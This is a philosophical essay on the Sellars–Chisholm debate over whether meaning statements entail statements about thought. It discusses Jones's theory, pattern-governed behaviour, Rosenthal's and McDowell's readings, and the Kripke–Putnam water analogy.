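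The classification can be strict or loose. If Germans used "oder" only when both alternatives may be true, and English speakers used "or" only when exactly one is, a translator would still call an "oder" an •or• for some purposes but not for others. Sellars concluded that there is no sharp line between sameness and similarity of meaning. Similarly, a cricket fan can explain that the bowler is like the pitcher in baseball.

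A meaning statement doesn't spell out the role, since the hearer relies on his own skill with the English word. Someone could instead list the rules for "und". One rule is that anyone who accepts "Es regnet und es ist kalt" may infer "Es regnet". Sellars thought that a person could in principle describe a whole language this way, without any meaning statements, though in practice speakers would find it nearly impossible to write out the rules for words they use every day.

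The sentence "'Und's are •and•s" doesn't mention thoughts. This doesn't yet answer Chisholm, because a statement can entail things it doesn't mention. "She is a widow", for example, entails a death without mentioning one. Whether a word could have a role without anyone having thoughts depends on what such roles consist of.

### Perceiving, inferring and acting

Sellars distinguished three kinds of patterned behaviour that he considered essential to any language. In a *language entry transition*, a speaker responds in words to something she perceives. For example, she sees drops on the window and says "It is raining". In an *intra-linguistic move*, she goes from some words to others, for example by adding "so the street will be wet". In a *language departure transition*, she goes from words to action, as when she says "I'll put on my boots" and puts them on. A word's role is its place in all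 of these patterns.

The inference about the street is not valid by its logical form alone, and many logicians would say it needs an extra premise about rain and streets. Sellars regarded such inferences as good without the extra premise and as part of what gives "raining" its meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*.

What speakers avoid saying matters even more. Tom may pronounce "It is not raining" perfectly, but if he is also apt to say "It is raining and it is not raining" when he is serious and the weather matters to him, Sellars would deny that he has *said* that it is not raining. Tom's "not" doesn't exclude anything, so it isn't a •not•.

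Sellars accepted that there is "all the difference in the world" between a parrot that says "2 + 2 = 4" and a child who says it and knows what it means. But he thought the difference lay in how the child's utterances fit with each other and with the circumstances. The child can use the sum to count apples, and she objects if someone says "2 + 2 = 5". Her knowledge of the meaning is a skill, and she can have it before she can define "2" or "plus".

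Sellars and Grice began with different kinds of speech. A Gricean speaker performs an action in order to affect an audience. Sellars pointed out that much of thinking isn't action. A man can decide to look into the next room, but he cannot decide to take there to be a burglar in it. If every use of words were an action, then perceiving, inferring and willing would have to take place in some medium other than words, and words would only be tools for expressing the results. Sellars therefore started with candid remarks that have no further purpose, which he called thinking-out-loud. His standard case is like that of a woman alone in her kitchen who mutters "It's raining", which is awkward for Grice because she has no audience.

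This starting point makes T, the statement that S has a thought that p, ambiguous. In 1974 Sellars proposed a theory called Verbal Behaviorism, which he admitted was "radically oversimplified". It equates having the thought that it is raining with candidly saying so or being about to say so. On this theory a candid, meaningful remark about the rain is a thought about the rain, so T follows from M, the statement that S's utterance means that p, without further argument. But T then doesn't describe what goes on inside the speaker, whereas the thoughts that Chisholm and Sellars argued about are inner episodes that occur before speech and cause it.

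### Training and conformity

If speaking correctly required consulting rules, children would have to understand the rules before they had a language to understand them in. Saying that children "follow" rules merely by behaving regularly does not solve this problem, because in that sense, as Sellars observed, thunder follows a rule when it comes after lightning.

His solution in 1974 was pattern-governed behaviour. Behaviour is pattern-governed when it shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to produce that pattern and extinguished the tendency to depart from it. The animal or person need not intend to produce the pattern. In Sellars's example, the dance of bees, natural selection did the reinforcing. Parents and teachers deliberately reinforce such patterns in children.

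The adults reason roughly that children ought to respond to red things with "This is red", so adults ought to praise them when they do and correct them when they don't. The first "ought" concerns how the child should be, while the second concerns what the adults should do. Only the adults need to know these rules. Sellars pointed out that people also accept standards of the first kind outside language. A man ought to feel sorrow when his friend is bereaved, and his feelings are wrong in some way if he doesn't, even though he can't simply choose to feel it.

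When a one-year-old first says "book", her father may report that she said "book". According to Sellars, he is classifying a sound at this stage, and it counts as a word only "by courtesy and anticipation". She may make the same sound at a shoe or at nothing, and she draws no conclusions from it. It becomes a •book• when she responds to books with it, draws conclusions from it and acts on them. Sellars thought that she gropes at all these abilities together until she masters them, rather than acquiring them one at a time, with names first and logical words later. Eventually she can also talk about words and correct other people's use of them and her own.

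A child's words can acquire a role without her having any thoughts about rules, but her parents' thoughts about rules help explain how the words acquire it. This is one reason critics accuse Sellars of smuggling thoughts into his account of meaning. Bees' dances show that a pattern can arise without a trainer, though Sellars called them only a "so-called" language.

### Jones's theory

The people in Sellars's story speak what he called a Rylean language, after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who analysed most talk about minds as talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. It has words for public objects and their observable properties, and ways to say "and", "not", "all" and "if this were so, that would happen". Its speakers can make statements about meaning, call remarks true or false, and offer crude theories about why things that look alike sometimes behave differently, but they have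 no words for thoughts, sensations or feelings.

These people can already say what a remark is about. A villager can say that Dick's remark was about a river monster, whether or not the monster exists. The villager's report has one of the features that Chisholm treated as signs of the mental, but it describes speech rather than thought.

A man called Jones now notices that Dick acts sensibly whether or not he speaks. On some days Dick says, "The river is rising, so the path will flood. I'll go over the hill," and then takes the hill road. His neighbours can follow his reasoning because he has said it aloud. On other days he takes the hill road without a word, and the choice is just as sensible. To explain this, Jones supposes that something like speech goes on inside Dick even when he is silent, and that when Dick does speak, his words are the last stage of a process that begins with this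 inner speech. Jones calls these inner episodes thoughts, and on his theory they are what send Dick over the hill, even on the days when he talks.

Jones models thoughts on spoken remarks and, like physicists who modelled light on water waves, has to say which features of his model apply. Thoughts, like remarks, have meanings and are about things. Rosenthal adds that thoughts differ from one another as assertions differ from expressions of desire, so Dick can think that the river is falling or want it to fall. But Jones doesn't believe that there is a hidden tongue inside Dick or that his thoughts make a sound. Nor does he identify them with mental images of words, a concept he doesn't have. He doesn't say what thoughts are made of, so later investigators could discover that they are events in the brain.

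It is less clear whether thoughts have the grammar of sentences. Rosenthal argues that nothing in Jones's theory requires them to. People can often express a thought equally well in sentences with different structures, so assigning one of those structures to the thought would be arbitrary.

Sellars also warned against treating all speech as the use of a tool. Dick may choose his words to achieve something, but this doesn't mean that he uses words as he might use a spade whenever he expresses a thought.

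At first, people apply the theory to themselves as they do to others. Tom watches Dick and concludes, "Dick is thinking that the path will flood." Dick considers his own behaviour and concludes the same about himself. Jones then trains Dick, applauding when he says "I am thinking that the path will flood" and his behaviour supports it, and frowning when his behaviour doesn't. In time, Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing what he does. He can now find out what he thinks in a way nobody else can. But he can still be wrong, and his behaviour still counts as evidence about his thoughts.

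Sellars didn't explain why the training should work. Rosenthal suggests that "It's raining" and "I think it's raining" are appropriate in nearly the same circumstances, although one can be true when the other is false. Someone ready to say one is therefore ready to say the other, and with practice moves from one to the other without looking for evidence. He compares thoughts to genes, which biologists first posited to explain inheritance and only later saw under microscopes.

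If the story makes sense, Jones's neighbours understood meaning statements before anyone had a concept of a thought. Sellars concluded that "means" isn't defined in terms of thoughts, since Jones modelled his concept of a thought on speech whose meaning people could already describe. This is a good argument about definition but a less conclusive one about entailment, because people can grasp a concept long before they have the concepts needed to state everything that follows from it. A child can recognise triangles without any concept of an angle in degrees, yet reflection alone can eventually show her that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees. A defender of conceptual entailment could say that Jones similarly discovered something that follows from meaning statements.

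Rosenthal, by contrast, grants that a statement about what a speaker means entails a statement about the speaker's thoughts, but only given Jones's theory. People have used the theory for so long that they make the inference automatically, without noticing that it depends on the theory. This explains why Chisholm's view seems obvious to many people, though the inference could feel just as automatic if it came from the concepts themselves.

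### What exists first and what people understand first

Jones's neighbours had thoughts all along. Thought therefore comes before speech in the order of being but after it in the order of knowing, just as the measles virus causes the rash but we learn of the rash first. In a letter to Chisholm quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars rejected one particular analysis of meaning, on which "this sentence means that p" is short for "this sentence expresses a thought, and the thought is about p".

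Sellars also did not claim that children speak before they think, or that people think only in words. In his early work he denied thought to creatures without language, but he later allowed that animals represent things and draw simple conclusions, such as inferring from smoke here that there is fire nearby. On his later view, animals lack a way to represent the general principle that wherever there is smoke there is fire.

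The villagers had thoughts from the beginning, so the story contains no meaningful speech without thought. It describes people who know that M is true but do not yet know that T is. Someone could accept the whole story and still believe that M is never true unless T is.

### Could people learn what a thought is from consciousness?

Noticing our own conscious thoughts doesn't explain how we acquired the concept of a thought. A woman can't notice that she is thinking about rain, for example, unless she already has that concept. Rosenthal's doubt about the Griceans also applies, then, to an objection many readers will have, that Jones's effort was unnecessary because everybody knows what thoughts are from having conscious ones.

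Perhaps she simply reads it off the thought, since nothing seems to stand between her and her own mind. Rosenthal replies that how a conscious thought appears to her cannot show whether her access to it is direct. A man looking through a very clean window may also have the impression that nothing is between him and the garden, and he has to put out his hand to find out whether there is glass.

Other people can investigate what a person thinks by observing what she says and does, and they may find that she is wrong about it. Some philosophers deny that conscious states can differ from how they appear, which would rule out such a check. Rosenthal objects that the only reason to believe this is a prior decision to count only appearances as evidence.

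He also asks how she could know that her neighbour has states of the same kind. She understands her neighbour's thoughts through what prompts them and what they lead him to say and do. She can't learn the causes and effects of her own thoughts from consciousness. If she had learned what a thought is only from consciousness, she would have no reason to classify his states with hers. On Jones's theory this problem doesn't arise, because she learned the concept as one that applies to everybody.

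These arguments are persuasive against the view that consciousness alone could supply the concept. Rosenthal deals more briefly with the possibility that the concept is innate. He says that without independent support, this proposal is only a colourful way of admitting that one has no explanation. But psychologists can look for such support, for instance by testing what infants expect of other people before they learn to talk.

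Sellars's story has a larger gap. It begins with people who have already mastered a language, then adds the vocabulary of meaning without explaining how they came to understand it. Rosenthal thinks they could learn it by noticing how remarks are connected with other remarks, behaviour and the surroundings. This is plausible for "It's raining", because everyone can see the rain. It is less obvious that anyone could work out the meaning of remarks about last year's harvest or the river monster in this way without any idea that the speaker remembers or believes anything.

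### Does meaning relate words to things?

John McDowell, who accepts much of Sellars's philosophy, objects to Sellars's claim that meaning is not a relation between words and things. The German phrase "der Mond" refers to the moon, which seems to be a relation between a phrase and an object. McDowell thinks people's words and thoughts relate directly to the things they are about. If a statement about meaning only compares German words with English ones, it is hard to see how a person could use it to explain what Germans are talking about.

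Part of the reply is that Sellars did connect words to things. Language entry transitions begin with things people perceive, and departure transitions end with changes people make to things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many such ties in his work, some causal, some spatial and temporal, and some a matter of rules. He also held that simple factual statements, considered as natural objects, form a kind of map of their surroundings, a relation he called picturing. But he denied that a person who makes a meaning statement is stating one of these relations. Similarly, when we call someone a goalkeeper, we state her role rather than her position relative to a goal, although there could be no goalkeepers without goals.

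McDowell can answer that he was asking about a different tie from any of these. The moon can cause a howl that isn't about the moon, so being caused by something is different from being about it. Statements of reference support his point more strongly than statements of meaning do. "Venedig" and "die Königin der Adria" (the Queen of the Adriatic) both refer to Venice, although they have different roles in German. Sellars said that each expression has a role equivalent, in a technical sense, to that of •Venice•. But this equivalence depends partly on which city people call the Queen of the Adriatic, and not just on the rules for a name like "Venedig". Sellars's account of reference therefore seems to need the relation to the city that he removed from the analysis of meaning.

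Even if McDowell is right about this, it doesn't help Chisholm much. Sellars would have to give up his claim that "means" is a form of "are", but he could still deny that meaning statements are abbreviated statements about thoughts, because a relation between "der Mond" and the moon is not a relation between "der Mond" and a thought.

### Can the rules be described without "ought"?

When people say that "und" has a certain role, they imply that there are correct and incorrect ways to use it. Sellars thought that facts about knowledge could not be analysed completely into facts of other kinds, and he compared the attempt to the mistake of defining moral terms in non-moral ones. He took a similar view of meaning. As O'Shea (2017) shows in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, however, Sellars also held that scientists could in principle describe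 and causally explain everything people do with language without using any semantic or prescriptive terms.

O'Shea reconciles these claims using Sellars's distinction between two senses of "role". The role of "und" as an expression is to join sentences, which can't be described without the vocabulary of grammar and meaning. But a question about the role of the *sound* may be about what causes it and what it causes, like a chemist's question about the role of an acid in a reaction. That question can be answered in purely causal terms.

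Sellars's successors have tended to emphasise one half of his view. Richard Rorty compared entering the community of language users to acquiring rights and responsibilities on one's eighteenth birthday, which changes a person's relations with others but nothing inside her. He concluded that Sellars was not offering a theory of how the mind works, though O'Shea disputes this. Rosenthal, by contrast, suggests that the rules of language are abstractions from very complicated dispositions to speak, and that someone could in principle describe these without using "ought". In any case, he says, the question of norms can be left aside because Jones needs only an account of speaker meaning that makes no appeal to thoughts.

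Chisholm's example of Karl and the fox shows why it is hard to describe meaning without saying which uses of a word are correct. If the rule for "Hund" summarises what German speakers are disposed to say, it will include their disposition to call a fox "Hund" in poor light. Rosenthal could point out that Karl is also disposed to take the word back when he gets a closer look, and that his neighbours are disposed to correct him. This accounts for mistakes that people would eventually notice. But calling these later responses *corrections* implies that they are better than the first one. If the neighbours all shared a mistake and "corrected" Karl when he was right, a list of dispositions alone would not show that they were wrong.

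Sellars's own position avoids this difficulty because he didn't expect a causal description to establish which uses are correct. A physicist could record every movement in a chess match, and even predict that a player will protest when her opponent moves a rook diagonally, without using the word "illegal". The physicist would have explained the protest but not said whether it was justified. But O'Shea admits that Sellars never made fully clear how a causal account could be complete while the language of rules remains indispensable.

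The dispute affects what an observer needs to know to establish M. If Rosenthal is right, the observer only needs to know how a speaker is disposed to use the words. If the rules are irreducible, the observer also needs to know whose standards apply to the speaker, which can't be determined from a record of the speaker's own dispositions.

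## Whether water and molecules are a good comparison for meaning and thought

In a 1956 letter that Feigl and colleagues printed and Rosenthal quotes, Chisholm asked whether people who gave "just a little bit of thought to the semantical statements they make" wouldn't see that those statements entail statements about thoughts. If he was right, the villagers in Sellars's story didn't need Jones's theory to see the connection, just as nobody needs a theory to see that bachelors are unmarried.

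Chisholm meant the thoughts of "the people whose language is being discussed". Sellars's examples of semantical statements include "'Rot' means red", which is about the German language, not any particular speaker. Chisholm was therefore asking whether the villagers would see that German speakers have thoughts about red things. Even if they would, it wouldn't follow that whatever produces a meaningful word has a thought, which is what the step from M to T requires.

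Tsuchiya points out in *Meaning and Intentionality* that the two men both rejected the attempt to translate talk of thinking and believing into a purely behavioural vocabulary. They also agreed that people have thoughts and that speech depends on them, but they disagreed about what the villagers could find out by reflection.

The answer matters a great deal to Sellars's argument. Willem deVries explains in *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* that Sellars didn't need the story of Jones to be true. He needed a coherent alternative, with some empirical plausibility, to the view that people get the concept of a thought directly from having thoughts or are born with it. If the villagers' statements about meaning already committed them to the existence of thoughts, and a moment's reflection would show them this, then the story describes people who have the concept but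 haven't noticed, rather than people who lack it.

Sellars can share the impression Chisholm appeals to in his question but explain it differently, so the question doesn't prove that statements about meaning entail statements about thought. On Rosenthal's account of Sellars's position, the villagers could infer thoughts from meanings, but only after Jones had given them a theory connecting the two.

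### Two pairs of statements

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars conceived of thoughts by analogy with the tiny entities that physicists posit. Water molecules are a familiar example of such entities. A three-year-old understands "There is water in the glass" and can check it by looking or drinking. But she doesn't understand "There are H2O molecules in the glass", and for most of history nobody did.

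An adult who has learned some chemistry can go from one to the other:

1. There is water in the glass.
2. Water consists of H2O molecules.
3. So there are H2O molecules in the glass.

According to Sellars, someone who has learned Jones's theory can reason in the same way about a remark:

1. Dick's remark means that the river is rising.
2. A remark that means something is the last stage of a process that begins with a thought of the same content.
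3. So Dick had a thought that the river is rising.

Both arguments need their second line to reach the conclusion, and the history of chemistry shows that such a line can be false. John Dalton, who introduced modern atomic theory in the early nineteenth century, believed that a particle of water contained one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen. He understood "There is water in the glass" as well as anyone does now, but his theory led him from that true statement to a false one about what the glass contained. Chemists took another half-century to agree on H2O.

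The reverse inferences fail in both cases. On a humid day, the air inside an empty glass contains plenty of H2O molecules, but the glass has no water in it to drink. Dick can think that the river is rising and keep quiet.

Chisholm would have objected to calling the second line of the argument about Dick a theory. He could say that it spells out what the first line means, as "bachelors are unmarried" spells out what "bachelor" means. Comparing the arguments doesn't refute him, since a missing premise can be either a scientific theory or a definition. The comparison shows only that if the line about remarks and thoughts is like the line about water, Sellars can explain why people make the inference without conceding that it is conceptual.

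The comparison is also imperfect because water consists of H2O molecules, whereas a remark doesn't consist of thoughts. Pouring water away removes its molecules too, but Dick's thought may be over before he speaks. Chemists explain water by its composition, while Jones explains remarks by their causes. This makes little difference to the arguments above, because a law about causes can serve as a premise just as well as a statement about composition. It will matter a great deal in the later argument about what is necessary.

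### What a theory explains

Sellars, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that theories explain why things obey the laws they do "to the extent that they do". For example, a gas obeys the Boyle-Charles law because it is a cloud of molecules that behave in certain ways. Sellars rejected the common view that observers first collect regularities and theorists then look for assumptions from which the regularities follow.

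Under that law, pressure multiplied by volume and divided by temperature, measured from absolute zero, stays the same for a fixed quantity of gas. Halving the volume at a steady temperature therefore doubles the pressure. According to the molecular theory, this happens because molecules exert pressure by hitting the walls of the container, and in half the space they hit each part of the walls twice as often. The theory also explains why the law fails when the gas is very strongly compressed. Molecules take up room and attract one another, and at high pressure these effects are no longer negligible. Someone who knew only the regularity would have to record the failures as exceptions.

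The villagers' behavior has regularities of this kind too. People who say "The path will flood" usually take the hill road, but one morning Dick says it and walks off along the path. Jones can explain the exception by supposing that Dick also thought he would get across before the water rose, but didn't say so.

On Sellars's view, Jones posited real events that cause speech, so the statement that Dick had a thought makes a further claim about him, beyond how he talks, which could turn out to be false. If Jones had merely invented a shorter way to describe how people talk, T would restate part of M, and the inference from M to T would be trivial.

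People who accept a theory also let it correct the statements they started from. If a laboratory finds no H2O in a bottle of clear liquid, the owner stops calling the liquid water, even if it looks right. The lack of H2O is now a reason for the owner to deny that the liquid is water, though the child of three knows of no such reason. The villagers may come to do the same with speech. Suppose they hear "The river is rising" from behind a hedge and run to move their sheep, but then find that the speaker was a tame starling. They say that nobody was telling them anything. This will look like a rule about the word "telling" to an outsider who meets them long after Jones's time. He can't know just by watching them whether they made the connection by reflecting on the word or learned it along with the theory.

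### Why the inference feels obvious

The outsider's difficulty fits Rosenthal's view that people have absorbed Jones's theory so thoroughly that they now move from meaning to thought automatically. He also traces Chisholm's question to the idea that people know about thoughts mainly through awareness of their own. Rosenthal holds that this idea seems right only because people now apply the theory to themselves without noticing.

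Research on children offers the diagnosis some support. DeVries reports that Sellars's story inspired the "theory theory" in psychology, which holds that young children acquire something like a theory and use it to interpret what other people do. If they do, no adult will remember being without it, and its consequences will seem obvious. But this doesn't show that children understand meaning before thought. They might learn to talk about what people mean and what people think at the same time, without going through a stage like the villagers'.

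How obvious the inference feels can't settle the matter, because conceptual truths feel obvious too. Rosenthal's claim that Chisholm relied on first-person awareness is also open to doubt, since Chisholm's question is about what the villagers would find in their own semantical statements and doesn't mention introspection.

A better test is to suppose that the theory is false and ask whether the original statement would still be true. If chemists discovered that they had been wrong about molecules, there would still be water in the glass. By contrast, no discovery could show that bachelors had been married all along. What would people say if Jones's theory turned out to be false?

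Paul Churchland, who had studied under Sellars, argued in 1981 that people's ordinary conception of beliefs and desires is probably mistaken. He expected neuroscientists to find nothing in the brain that corresponds to it. Critics replied that his position refutes itself, because if he has no beliefs, his sentences mean nothing and he hasn't asserted anything. This reply assumes that statements about meaning entail statements about thought. Churchland answered with a parody, in which a believer in vital spirit tells a sceptic that if there is no such thing, the sceptic must be dead and his words must be meaningless noise. The believer has assumed that nothing can live without vital spirit, which is what the sceptic denies.

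The parody shows that the critics need a separate argument that meaning requires belief, but it doesn't rule one out. Biologists could drop vital spirit because they had explained growth and reproduction without it, and nobody has yet explained how people say meaningful things without appealing to beliefs at all. People may also react differently in the two cases. A man who learned that chemists had changed their minds about water would keep drinking it, but if he learned that nothing had ever gone on in his wife's mind, he would be unlikely to keep saying that she had meant what she said.

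That case is more extreme than Churchland's. He expected neuroscientists to find plenty going on in people's heads, but no beliefs. If they found other inner states that led people to speak and act as they do, many people would probably call those states thoughts, just as chemists kept the word "atom" after physicists had split one. It is therefore hard to construct a case in which Jones's theory fails completely and everyone can agree about what happens to meaning. Rosenthal's diagnosis may still be right, but people's reactions to such cases don't confirm it.

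### If water is necessarily H2O

When Chisholm and Sellars wrote their letters, most English-speaking philosophers assumed that if a statement could not have been false, one could show that it was true by reflecting on its words or concepts. Kripke and Putnam later persuaded many of them to give up this assumption, using water as one of their main examples.

Kripke's reasoning starts with how people use a word when they describe situations that might have existed. Suppose someone says that there might have been no water on Earth. She is talking about the stuff that actually fills the rivers, and supposing that it was absent. "H2O" works in the same way. Now if the two terms stand for the same stuff, and each stands for that stuff in every situation anyone describes, there is no possible situation in which there is one without the other. The argument has this form:

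1. If water is H2O, then necessarily water is H2O.
2. Water is H2O.
3. So necessarily water is H2O.

Philosophers can defend the first line by thinking about language. Only chemists could have established the second.

A person may seem able to imagine water that isn't H2O. Kripke said that in such cases she is really imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Her imagination hasn't failed, but she has misdescribed what she imagined.

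As a result, "There is water in the glass" doesn't conceptually entail "There are H2O molecules in the glass", yet the first could not be true without the second. If that is enough for entailment, the chemical theory is no longer needed as a premise, because the entailment holds whether or not anyone has thought of the theory. Aristotle's statements about water entailed, in this sense, that there was H2O, although he believed that water was an element and chemists only discovered the entailment later.

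If meaning and thought are related as water and H2O are, Chisholm and Sellars were each partly right. Chisholm was right that nobody's words have meaning without thoughts, and Sellars was right that the villagers could fully understand statements about meaning without knowing this. But Chisholm had asked whether a little reflection would reveal the connection to the villagers, and on this view it would not. Sellars could no longer use the coherence of his story to suggest that there might be meaning without thought. The ancient belief that water is an element was also coherent, and it gives nobody a reason to think that there might be water without H2O.

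Meaning and thought may not be related in the same way as water and molecules. Kripke's second line states what water is by giving its composition, whereas Jones's theory gives the cause of remarks. Even a cause that has never varied may be inessential, like the sun in the example of the red shoulders. To establish a necessary connection between meaning and thought, someone would have to show that coming from a thought is part of what it is for a remark to mean something.

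Sometimes a cause does become part of what a thing is. For centuries, doctors identified malaria by its recurring fevers. In 1880 Alphonse Laveran found a parasite in patients' blood, and a doctor today who sees the same fevers but rules out the parasite will say the patient has some other illness. "Malaria" now applies only to illness with that cause, while "red" applies to shoulders whatever made them red. Jones's theory could be entirely correct about human beings without settling whether "means" is more like "malaria" or "red".

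### A role or a kind

Putnam argued for his view of "water" by imagining a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ, but it tastes like water and quenches thirst. Many of the inhabitants speak English and call the liquid "water". A traveller from Earth would at first report that "water" has the same meaning there, but would correct the report after learning the liquid's chemistry. Putnam held that the word already referred to different liquids on the two planets in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart.

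Putnam aimed this story at Sellars from the start. According to Matsui's *Inferentialism and Semantic Externalism* (2020), he presented it at a conference in 1973, in a comment on Sellars's *Meaning as Functional Classification*, two years before the paper that made it famous. In the story, an Earthling in 1750 and her counterpart on Twin Earth both say "water" when they see a clear liquid in a stream, infer that it will quench their thirst, and bend down to drink. If those patterns are the word's role, that role is the same on both planets although the reference differs.

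Sellars gave a reply that Matsui describes as broadly inferentialist, meaning it explains the meaning of words mainly through the inferences speakers may draw with them. A defender of roles can argue that Sellars's patterns begin with the things people perceive, and these are H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other, so full descriptions of the two roles will differ. Putnam had also pointed out that speakers rely on experts to tell real gold from imitations, a practice he called the division of linguistic labour. This reliance can be part of a word's role too, provided the role belongs to a community and not just to one speaker.

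Twin Earth is a thought experiment about the word "water", and it leaves open whether "means" works the same way. Some words apply to anything that does a certain job. A clock may use a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water, and an imitation clock that keeps perfect time is a clock. Other words, such as "gold", apply only to things with a certain underlying nature, which even a perfect imitation lacks.

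If "means" is like "clock", then anything whose utterances have the right role means something by them, regardless of what goes on inside it. M is then relatively easy to establish, but T needs separate evidence. If "means" is like "gold", and the hidden nature of meaningful speech is that it comes from thoughts, then M can't be true without T. But a perfect imitation of meaningful speech would then not be meaningful, and an observer who had only heard the speech could not be sure of M. On either view, someone who has only a language model's remarks about the weather cannot establish that the model means something and then conclude that it has thoughts.

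Sellars classified words by their roles, as players classify chess pieces, so for him meaning is more like being a clock than being water, and the comparison with water is rather misleading. It does show how people can understand one statement long before they know of another that follows from it, which is the point he needed against Chisholm. But anyone who extends the comparison and treats meaning as having a hidden nature, as water does, will end up denying what Sellars said about meaning. He compared thoughts with molecules for a different purpose than he compared words with chess pieces.

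Ordinary practice fits his view but doesn't establish it. A linguist who visits an unfamiliar community works out what its words mean from how people use them, without examining anybody's brain. But she has only ever worked with human beings, who all have thoughts, so her practice can't show whether she would still go by use if she found it without thought.

The history of jade shows that people may have no settled answer until they meet such a case. For centuries they carved and traded jade as if it were one material. In the nineteenth century a chemist found that it was two, now called nephrite and jadeite. People could have decided that only one was real jade, but they kept using the word for both. Nothing in the earlier use of "jade" obviously required this. It may be equally unclear now whether "means" applies to speech that has the right role but a very different source.

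The word "thought" raises the same difficulty, because Jones described thoughts only by what they resemble and what they cause. If "thought" applies to any inner state that fits this description, a creature with a completely different brain could have thoughts. If it applies only to the kind of state that turned out to fit the description in humans, such a creature would have something else, even if its conversation were very similar to ours. Even on the broader reading, T requires an inner state of the right sort behind the remark, and the remark's role alone doesn't guarantee one.

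### Whether the villagers already need the concept of a thought

All of this assumes that the villagers can understand what people mean before they have heard of thoughts. Nobody doubts the corresponding claim about water, because people drank, boiled and sold water before there were chemists. But there is no record of a community that discussed the meanings of its words and had no notion of a thought.

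deVries distinguishes two complaints about this. Chisholm and Timm Triplett regard such a community as too implausible to take seriously. Ausonio Marras, who published five papers on Sellars between 1973 and 1977, one of them a reply to an answer from Sellars, regards it as incoherent. Marras's complaint is the more damaging, because a story can be far-fetched and still show that two concepts are distinct, but an incoherent story can't show anything.

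The words Sellars used to describe speech may already refer to thought. He began with *candid* remarks, and most people would explain that a candid person says what she thinks. He distinguished *saying* that it is not raining from merely producing the sounds, and we would naturally explain that someone who says it has something in mind. He also contrasted the parrot with the child who can add, and people commonly say that the parrot doesn't understand. If these explanations are definitions, the villagers have been talking about thoughts from the beginning, whereas the child of three can recognise water without testing for H2O.

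Sellars holds that the villagers' way of describing speech is autonomous, meaning that they can use it without borrowing anything from Jones. To defend this, he has to show how they can draw the same distinctions by other means. The parrot is an easy case, because the villagers can see that it does nothing else with its sum. Candour is harder to account for, because an insincere remark can have all the usual connections with other words and be delivered with a straight face.

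In a passage that deVries reproduces, Sellars emphasised that the villagers' language makes subtle use of the subjunctive conditional, so they can talk about what *would* happen. Without mentioning any thought, they can say that Dick's remark about the flood was candid if he would have said the same to his brother as to a stranger, would contradict anyone who denied it, and would move his own sheep.

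Chisholm's example of the man whose aunt is at the railway station suggests an objection. If Dick says that the path will flood and then sets off along it, he may still be sincere, because he may want to see the flood or believe that he has time to get across. A critic would say that the villagers need mental terms to explain this. But they can say instead that if someone asked him why he was going that way, he would answer "I'm going to watch" or "I'll be across by noon". The villagers can ask questions and understand the answers, whereas the theorists Chisholm criticised had only stimuli and responses to work with.

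The answers also have to be candid. Judging this would be circular if the villagers had to establish that one remark was candid before they could consider the next, but they can weigh the remarks together, as a magistrate does with a dozen witnesses. She doesn't begin by trusting any of them, but she can tell which to discount as their statements and the physical evidence come to fit together. The villagers will have no exact definition of candour, but Sellars needs only that they can use the concept, just as people can sort ripe plums from unripe ones without being able to define ripeness.

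A critic in Marras's position could object that villagers who do all this already treat Dick as a thinker and lack only the word, just as a small girl who complains when her brother gets the larger slice has some grasp of fairness before she learns the word for it. The story contains a good answer, which is that the villagers are puzzled when Dick behaves sensibly in silence. If they already conceived of him as having thoughts that he might or might not express, his silence would not have puzzled them, and Jones would have had nothing to explain.

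Even before Jones comes along, however, the villagers can say that if somebody had asked the silent Dick, he would have answered that the path was going to flood. Many people mean something close to this when they say that he thought so. "Dick has a thought" may therefore mean only that he is ready to speak and act in certain ways, or it may mean that something going on in him makes him ready. Someone who reflected a little on what it takes for Dick's remarks to be candid and meaningful might well conclude that he has thoughts in the first sense, which would give some basis to Chisholm's impression that reflection is enough. But Chisholm and Sellars were arguing about thoughts in the second sense, as inner episodes, and the villagers still need Jones for those.

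Rosenthal also defends the autonomy of the villagers' description against readers who find it incredible that people could understand speech without knowing that they were expressing thoughts. He replies that they would know this only if all their thoughts were conscious, and not all thoughts are. When the solution to a nagging problem suddenly occurs to someone, unconscious thinking must have produced it. If some thoughts are unconscious, he argues, then all of them could have been, and people would still have been able to tell what others meant.

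The step from some to all is weak, since the fact that some banknotes are forged doesn't show that all of them could have been. His better argument is that people usually find out what others think by first understanding what they say, so a listener doesn't need to know the speaker's thought beforehand. But this is a point about evidence and doesn't rule out a conceptual connection. Someone can learn that a man has had a sibling by hearing that he is a twin, and being a twin still entails having had one.

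Gauker (2026) objects that Sellars explains meaning through rule-governed moves and transitions but never makes clear what these are, and gives no basis for evaluating them. Suppose a woman says "It is raining, so the street will be wet". A recording could play the same sounds in the same order, so what makes hers an inference? The obvious answer is that she takes the rain to be a reason for expecting wet streets, but taking something to be a reason sounds very much like thinking. A follower of Sellars would answer that she'd withdraw the second half if she found that it wasn't raining, and that her neighbours would correct her if she drew a foolish conclusion. This may be right, but the account has to say which withdrawals and corrections matter without using the idea of a reason that somebody has in mind. If Gauker is right, Sellars didn't do this, and his description of the villagers would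 be unfinished. That would be a lesser fault than incoherence, but it would leave uncertain whether the finished version would do without thoughts.

Gauker also complains that Sellars modelled thoughts only on speech that people direct to themselves, and so neglected basic communication between people. This matters for candour because the villagers need to distinguish candid remarks from others when they bargain, joke, flatter and lie. If all their speech were like that of a woman muttering about the rain in an empty kitchen, they would have nobody to deceive and would hardly need the distinction.

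Sellars's defence works better for sentence meaning than for speaker meaning. To establish the role of "raining", the villagers need only be right about most of what people say about the weather, so a few undetected lies make no difference. They don't have to consider what any one speaker had in mind. This is enough to answer Chisholm's question, which was about statements such as "'Rot' means red". The villagers could understand and use such statements without the concept of an inner episode, although this doesn't show that the statements could be true if nobody had inner episodes.

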